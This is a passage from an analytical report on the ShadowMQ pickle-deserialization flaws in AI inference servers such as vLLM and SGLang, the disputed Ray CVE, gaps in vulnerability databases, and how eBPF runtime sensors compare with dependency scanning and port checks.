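Lumelsky reported thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the public internet. The team found them by searching for the distinctive bytes that ZeroMQ sends when a connection begins. Those bytes show that a program uses ZeroMQ, but not whether it unpickles its messages, and most programs that use ZeroMQ have nothing to do with AI. Lumelsky wrote that some sockets clearly belonged to working inference servers, but didn't say how many. The number of AI servers open to a ShadowMQ attack could have been anywhere from a handful to a large part of the total. The vLLM flaw would hardly have added to that number, since it affects the machine that makes the connection.

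There is also no sign of a criminal campaign like the ones against Ray. CISA recorded no known exploitation when it assessed the flaws in Llama Stack, vLLM, TensorRT-LLM and Max, though it made each assessment within about a day of the CVE's publication. Oligo filmed working ShadowMQ attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Max, but attackers may never have used the weakness.

### Did copying spread the flaw?

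Lumelsky was more surprised by how the flaw had spread than by the flaw itself. He wrote that developers had copied files, including the unsafe code, from one project to another, sometimes line for line. His best evidence is from SGLang, whose developers began the vulnerable file with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". He also reported that Modular had borrowed logic from both vLLM and SGLang. A chain of copying across the three projects is believable, though the Modular link rests only on his reading of the code.

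He offered no such evidence for the other three. Oligo found the flaw in Llama Stack first, and The Hacker News later called Meta's flaw "the root cause", but researchers don't necessarily find flaws in the order programmers wrote them. Lumelsky didn't identify any project that had copied from Llama Stack. Meta's, NVIDIA's and Microsoft's programmers may all have copied from somebody, or they may have picked the same convenient function from the same library's manual, where by Oligo's account it had been for about eight years. His evidence doesn't fully support his closing claim that the whole chain of flaws arose "because one project copied another's code".

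The best remedy depends on which explanation is correct. When a flaw spreads by copying, the maintainers who fix the original should warn the projects that copied it, and a comment like SGLang's makes those projects easy to find. If several teams chose the same unsafe function independently, fixing one project doesn't protect the others, and a warning in the library's manual would help more.

SGLang's later history suggests that a project can keep producing the flaw whether or not its developers copy code. In February 2026 Igor Stepansky of Orca Security, a cloud security company, found two more SGLang components that unpickled network messages from anyone. SGLang's developers had added one of them, part of the image-generation system, on 5 November 2025, eight days before Lumelsky published his findings. It listened on every network interface, and the code ignored the setting for choosing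 a narrower address. Stepansky didn't establish whether anyone had copied this code. The component called pickle's loading function directly, so removing recv_pyobj from PyZMQ wouldn't have prevented the flaw. He counted more than 20 such calls across SGLang.

Both components were off by default, so an ordinary text-only SGLang server wasn't at risk from them. SGLang's maintainers didn't answer Orca or CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, and Orca published in March with no fix available. Christopher Cullen of CERT/CC had written a patch that read messages as msgpack but fell back on pickle if that failed, so that older parts of SGLang would keep working. An attacker could still reach the old code by sending a pickle, which would fail as msgpack. Cullen therefore also restricted the socket to the local machine, which blocked attacks from outside. CERT/CC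 later recorded that SGLang 0.5.10 fixed the flaws.

By July SGLang had another vulnerability, CVE-2026-14890, in a subsystem that backs up parts of large models. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported that there was no patch and that the maintainers had again not replied. They had started to move SGLang to msgpack, and users could already turn pickle off for messages between its processes, but pickle was still on by default.

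### Components that developers install whole

Developers install far more outside code than they copy, and Lumelsky has written for Oligo Security about several of the components they install. ShellTorch is Oligo's name for a group of flaws in the inference server TorchServe, with severity scores up to 9.9. *More Models, More ProbLLMs* covers flaws in Ollama.

Another article describes a way around the fix for CVE-2024-3660, a flaw in the neural-network library Keras. Lumelsky called this bypass a downgrade attack, the general term for making software fall back to an older, less protected mode.

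He has also written about npm, the public registry where developers get JavaScript packages, and the risks AI agents add to attacks on it.

An installed component keeps its name and version number, so when its maintainers publish a fix, users can check whether they need it. When someone copies a file into another project and edits it, that project's maintainers lose this way of checking.

### Why developers keep choosing pickle

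Lumelsky argues that open-source AI projects compete on speed, so developers borrow whatever already runs fast, and that checking borrowed code takes much longer than copying it. He doesn't blame carelessness. Stepansky similarly says that pickle saves a team from having to define the structure of its data. These are only informed impressions, but they get some support from vLLM's maintainers, who declined to repair their old engine partly because it would have taken so much work.

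Lumelsky's second explanation is that documentation rarely warns about dangerous functions, and he calls recv_pyobj "a perfect example". Until Oligo complained, the PyZMQ manual did not warn that the function was dangerous. An older edition cautions only that it is slow, and the sample code unpickles whatever arrives from the network. A programmer who followed it would have written the ShadowMQ flaw. But the manual did say that the function used pickle, and anyone who looked up pickle in Python's manual would have found the warning.

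PyZMQ's maintainers rewrote the page after Oligo's report on Llama Stack, so the example was out of date by the time Lumelsky used it in November 2025. The maintainers say in the current manual that calling recv_pyobj means trusting incoming messages "with full arbitrary code execution", and their new sample code checks an HMAC before it unpickles anything. But the sample misspells the name of a required module and signs an undefined variable, so a developer who copies it will have to fix both errors.

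Lumelsky suggests that code assistants such as ChatGPT repeat common patterns, whether or not they are safe, because they learned from what programmers write. That is plausible, given how long the unsafe example stayed in the manual, but he didn't test how often any assistant recommends recv_pyobj or leaves out the warning.

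## Watching software run and scanning its code

Most companies use a dependency scanner to learn about flaws in the open-source code they install. The scanner lists a program's components and their version numbers, then looks each one up in a database of known vulnerabilities, without running the program. Lumelsky thinks scanners miss too much and wants companies to also watch their software while it runs.

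Lumelsky makes the case for watching software run in several posts, some written with colleagues. A scanner can report only the flaws in its database. Some flaws never get a CVE, and many scanners skip a CVE that is disputed. Even a complete database would leave gaps because, as Oligo's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* argues, code alone doesn't show what a company has deployed. Nor does it show who can connect to a program or which of its functions are in use. But an attack has to make the program do something, so a tool that watches for unusual behaviour may notice it even if nobody has catalogued the flaw.

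### Two meanings of "shadow vulnerability"

Oligo's term for flaws that scanners miss, "shadow vulnerabilities", predates the Ray affair. Its *Webinars & Videos* page includes a talk on them from DEF CON 31, a hacker conference held in August 2023. In the March 2024 report on Ray, the term meant a CVE that static scans don't show. Six months later, *Shining a Light on Shadow Vulnerabilities* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2024) required a real vulnerability without a CVE, though its main example, the Ray flaw, has one. *Shadow Vulnerabilities in AI* (Lumelsky, 2025) allowed flaws with or without a CVE, but by the ShadowMQ article that November, Lumelsky was again using the term for known flaws without one.

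Flaws without a CVE are far more common than disputed CVEs. Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE programme's board, found 120 disputed records among the 40,480 CVEs labelled 2025, and similar numbers for the two years before. In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects*, he reckoned that a security team could study all of them in a few days. In *Shadow, Ghost, and Phantasmawhatever Vulnerabilities*, Jericho (2026) put the number of flaws without a CVE in VulnDB, an independent database that he helps to run, at more than 116,000. The people who run databases can deal with disputed CVEs by handling one label better. For flaws without a CVE, either somebody has to find and record each one, or companies need a defence that works without a record.

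Jericho dismisses Oligo's term as marketing for an old problem. The CVE catalogue opened in 1999 with 321 records, when at least 3,700 vulnerabilities were known. The complaint about the name is fair, but these figures support Lumelsky's claim that scanners relying on CVEs miss a great deal.

Jericho's other, more damaging objection concerns NumPy, a library for numerical work. Oligo had complained that one version had no CVE even though it could run an attacker's code when a programmer used an insecure option. NumPy's documentation warns about that option, and Jericho argues that giving every documented risk a CVE would fill the catalogue with noise. He is right about NumPy, where the programmer has to choose the unsafe setting. The argument fits Ray less well, because until late 2025 Ray had no login for users to turn on.

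Jericho also criticised an Oligo article about a flaw in PaddlePaddle, an AI framework, because Oligo apparently hadn't told the developers or requested a CVE. If so, Oligo was adding to the problem it warned about. It handled ShadowMQ better, reporting its findings, and four of the flaws received CVEs.

### How databases handled the Ray flaw

In March 2024 the Oligo team noticed that OSV, Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities, did not contain the disputed Ray flaw, and asked its maintainers why. Leitschuh (2025), in *Google's OSV Fix Just Added 500+ New Advisories*, explained that OSV's software treated "disputed" as "withdrawn" when it imported records from the US government's database. The maintainers had confused disputed CVEs with rejected ones and had also wanted to avoid false alarms. Leitschuh raised the problem again in August 2025, and a one-line change restored more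 than 500 advisories. He also corrected the Ray entry in GitHub's database, which had the same fault.

So Lumelsky and his colleagues were right about the suppression, which lasted about a year and a half after they pointed it out. But it was never universal. Safety's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an entry in the database behind a Python dependency scanner, has a creation date of 28 November 2023, though that is also the CVE's publication date, so Safety may have added the entry later. JFrog's *Vulnerability or Not a Vulnerability?* (2026) describes the opposite problem. Scanners pick up a CVE as soon as it is public, and thousands of developers see a critical alert that the maintainer considers mistaken. One maintainer archived his project after such a dispute.

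The Ray entry was still inaccurate after it was restored. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) lists only two affected versions, 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. GitHub's record, which OSV republishes as *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023), covers every version up to 2.49.2. GitHub reviewed that record on 30 September 2025, and nobody has extended the range since. Python's advisory database added the flaw only in June 2026, with the same upper limit. Yet Ray 2.51 also had no login, and the login in Ray 2.52.0 was off by default. A scanner that relied on these records would warn a company running Ray 2.49 safely on a closed network, but would not report the open Jobs API to a company that had updated to 2.52.0, left the login off and put the dashboard on the internet.

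This supports Lumelsky's argument better than the missing entry did. Google could correct a mislabelled record with one line of code, but a list of version numbers can't show whether a company has exposed its cluster.

Companies that repackage open-source software also disagree about the flaw. Chainguard, which sells container images (ready-to-run bundles of software), marked one of its AI packages "Not affected" in *CGA-vgr6-vx7g-hww7* on the grounds that the vulnerable code was not present, but its explanation only repeated Anyscale's position. Echo, which maintains its own builds of Python packages, withdrew its Ray entry in May 2026 because Anyscale disputes the flaw, according to OSV's *ECHO-de8f-2ad3-e61d* (2026). But Red Hat's *CVE-2023-48022* treats the issue as a flaw and links to a December 2025 advisory for the company's AI inference server.

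Scanners also give different results on software other than Ray. Churakova (2025), at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, ran several on the same containers and found that their findings generally differed more than they overlapped. Trivy and Grype shared about 69% of their combined findings, but Trivy and OSV's tool shared only about 6%. Some of the difference arises because tools give the same flaw different names.

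### What a runtime sensor records

A program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, use the network or start another program. Each such request is a system call. Hunter and Rampal (2023), in *eBPF application development*, describe eBPF as a kernel technology that combines a small sandboxed virtual machine with a set of helper functions. Security companies use eBPF to record system calls and other events by running small programs inside the Linux kernel, without changing the applications they monitor.

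A list of system calls often isn't enough to identify an attack. For example, many programs start other programs when they launch, and an attacker's code may make the same request. Oligo's *Not All eBPF Sensors Are Created Equal* argues that tools relying on system calls alone miss serious attacks and produce many false alarms. Oligo's sensor is therefore designed to reconstruct the call stack, the chain of functions that led to each request. In the article's example, an intruder runs a harmless command that displays the current user's name. Most tools would ignore it, but the call stack shows that the command came from a part of the application that the intruder had exploited.

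For ShadowMQ, Lumelsky describes a sequence of three events: the inference server receives a network message through PyZMQ, pickle's loading function appears in the same call stack, and the server starts a new process. Servers do each of these things for good reasons, but a server that is only reading a message should not need to start another program. Detecting this sequence doesn't require a CVE. According to Lumelsky, it also works when a project calls pickle directly instead of through recv_pyobj, as in a later SGLang flaw.

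Lumelsky and Elbaz describe a "stack deviation" alert for Ray, which is triggered when an unusual chain of functions inside Ray ends in an unexpected process. The product then connects that process to whatever follows, such as a reverse shell or a miner.

This much detail can slow a program down. *App-Level eBPF Applications* (Lumelsky, 2024) compares two ways of attaching eBPF programs. Kernel probes add fairly little overhead, but they usually show only which process made a system call, so a security team can't tell whether the call came from the company's own code or from a library. User probes attach to functions inside the application and can show this, but every event makes the processor switch between the application and the kernel. Lumelsky reports that in some cases this raised the overhead by 200% compared with kernel probes.

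He says Oligo gets the detail of user probes from kernel probes, which is especially difficult in Python because the language manages its own call stack, but he doesn't explain how Oligo does it. Oligo says its sensor adds less than 1% to response times and uses under 360 megabytes of memory, but it doesn't describe the test behind these figures.

### Attacks that a sensor catches late or not at all

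By the time a sensor detects pickle starting a new process, the attacker's code is already running. That code may need only a moment to copy a password from the server's settings, and an alert can't undo the theft. Blocking the connection or removing pickle would have prevented the attack.

A late alert can still be useful. In the second campaign against Ray, Lumelsky and Elbaz found a reverse shell that had been open for 22 hours, and miners earn money only while they run. Acting on an alert in the first few minutes would have prevented most of the losses.

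Unusual behaviour is harder to recognise in Ray than in an inference server. The server does much the same thing all day, while Ray's users are supposed to submit new programs. A job may legitimately install software, run operating system commands or copy a large model to another machine. Lumelsky and Elbaz likened the second campaign's code to that of the applications already running on the clusters. A reverse shell or a connection to a mining pool would probably still stand out, but a job that read a company's model and uploaded it to cloud storage might look like an ordinary backup. Oligo's method therefore looks better suited to detecting attacks that use ShadowMQ than less conspicuous theft from Ray.

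### Checks that work without a sensor

A company could have found an exposed Ray dashboard by trying to connect to it from outside. Soon after Oligo reported the first campaign, Anyscale released a free tool for this, which it described in *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*. The tool tests whether a cluster's ports are open to the internet. It doesn't check what is running on them, according to Plushcap's summary of the post, also titled *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*. Commercial network scanners can also look for the flaw, as Pentest-Tools.com's *Anyscale Ray* shows, and both kinds of check work whether or not the CVE programme accepts Anyscale's argument.

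Lumelsky and Elbaz recommended Anyscale's tool in 2025 and acknowledged that companies could now detect the CVE, but in the same article they repeated a 2024 passage saying that code scanning and misconfiguration tools "will not be able to detect such attacks" because Anyscale had marked the flaw as disputed. This confuses an attack, such as mining coins on a cluster, with the exposure that makes it possible. A port check can't detect the mining, but it can detect that strangers are able to reach the cluster, whether or not the flaw is disputed, and the owner can then close the port.

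Outside checks don't reveal an intruder who is already on the private network, or a malicious web page that reaches Ray through a developer's browser. They help only people who think to run them, but runtime sensors have a similar limit, because a company has to know that it has a problem before it buys one.

Reading source code can reveal flaws before anyone deploys them. Lumelsky's team found ShadowMQ this way, before any of its flaws had a CVE. His argument is stronger against scanners that only compare version numbers than against static scanning in general. Version matching can also miss copied code, a known weakness that searching the code can address. *On the Security Blind Spots of Software Composition Analysis* (Dietrich, Rasheed and Jordan, 2023) examines how copied code escapes dependency scanners.

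Lumelsky recommends other defences alongside monitoring. In *Shadow Vulnerabilities in AI* he calls for several layers of defence, including sandboxes that limit what a library can do. The ShadowMQ article first advises installing the patches, then avoiding pickle for untrusted data and adding authentication. Both Ray reports recommend a closed network, firewall rules and a login in front of the dashboard before they mention monitoring. A company that followed the first part of that advice would have kept out the attackers in both campaigns.

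### Choosing what to fix first

Runtime visibility also helps a company decide which flaws to fix first. The CVE catalogue held more than 300,000 records in January 2026, according to runZero, and no company can repair every flaw in its software at once. It can start with the vulnerable functions its programs actually call. A team running vLLM's newer engine, for example, could put the pickle flaw in the old engine near the bottom of its list.

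Oligo Security advertises that its customer Sage, a software company, cut its backlog of vulnerabilities by 90% in under an hour. Fixing that many vulnerabilities would take much longer, so Sage presumably set most of the alerts aside as unimportant. Whether that was safe depends on how well a record of normal use predicts what an attacker can reach. A function that has never run in normal use may run when an attacker sends an unusual request.

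### The evidence from Oligo's own posts

Most of Oligo's posts on the subject end with an invitation to book a demonstration of its product. This commercial interest doesn't make their technical claims false, but it does make it important to separate Oligo's own findings from what its sensor detected. Some of the critics also have products to promote. Leitschuh was writing for Socket, which sells a tool for checking dependencies, and Jericho helps run a database that competes with the CVE catalogue.

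Oligo's published evidence on the Ray campaigns came mainly from exposed dashboards, their job histories and internet scans, while its evidence on ShadowMQ came from source code. Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote that the second Ray campaign did not affect or target any Oligo customer, so it didn't test the product against real attackers. Their screenshots show that the sensor can recognise a reverse shell and a miner, but not how many ordinary Ray jobs would set off the same alert.

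None of these posts includes a controlled comparison with scanning. A fair comparison would run the same attacks against Ray and several inference servers, some of them configured safely, and record what a dependency scanner, a port check, a code search and a runtime sensor each reported. It would also need to run for a few weeks while engineers did their normal work and kept changing their programs, because a sensor's false alarms would appear then.
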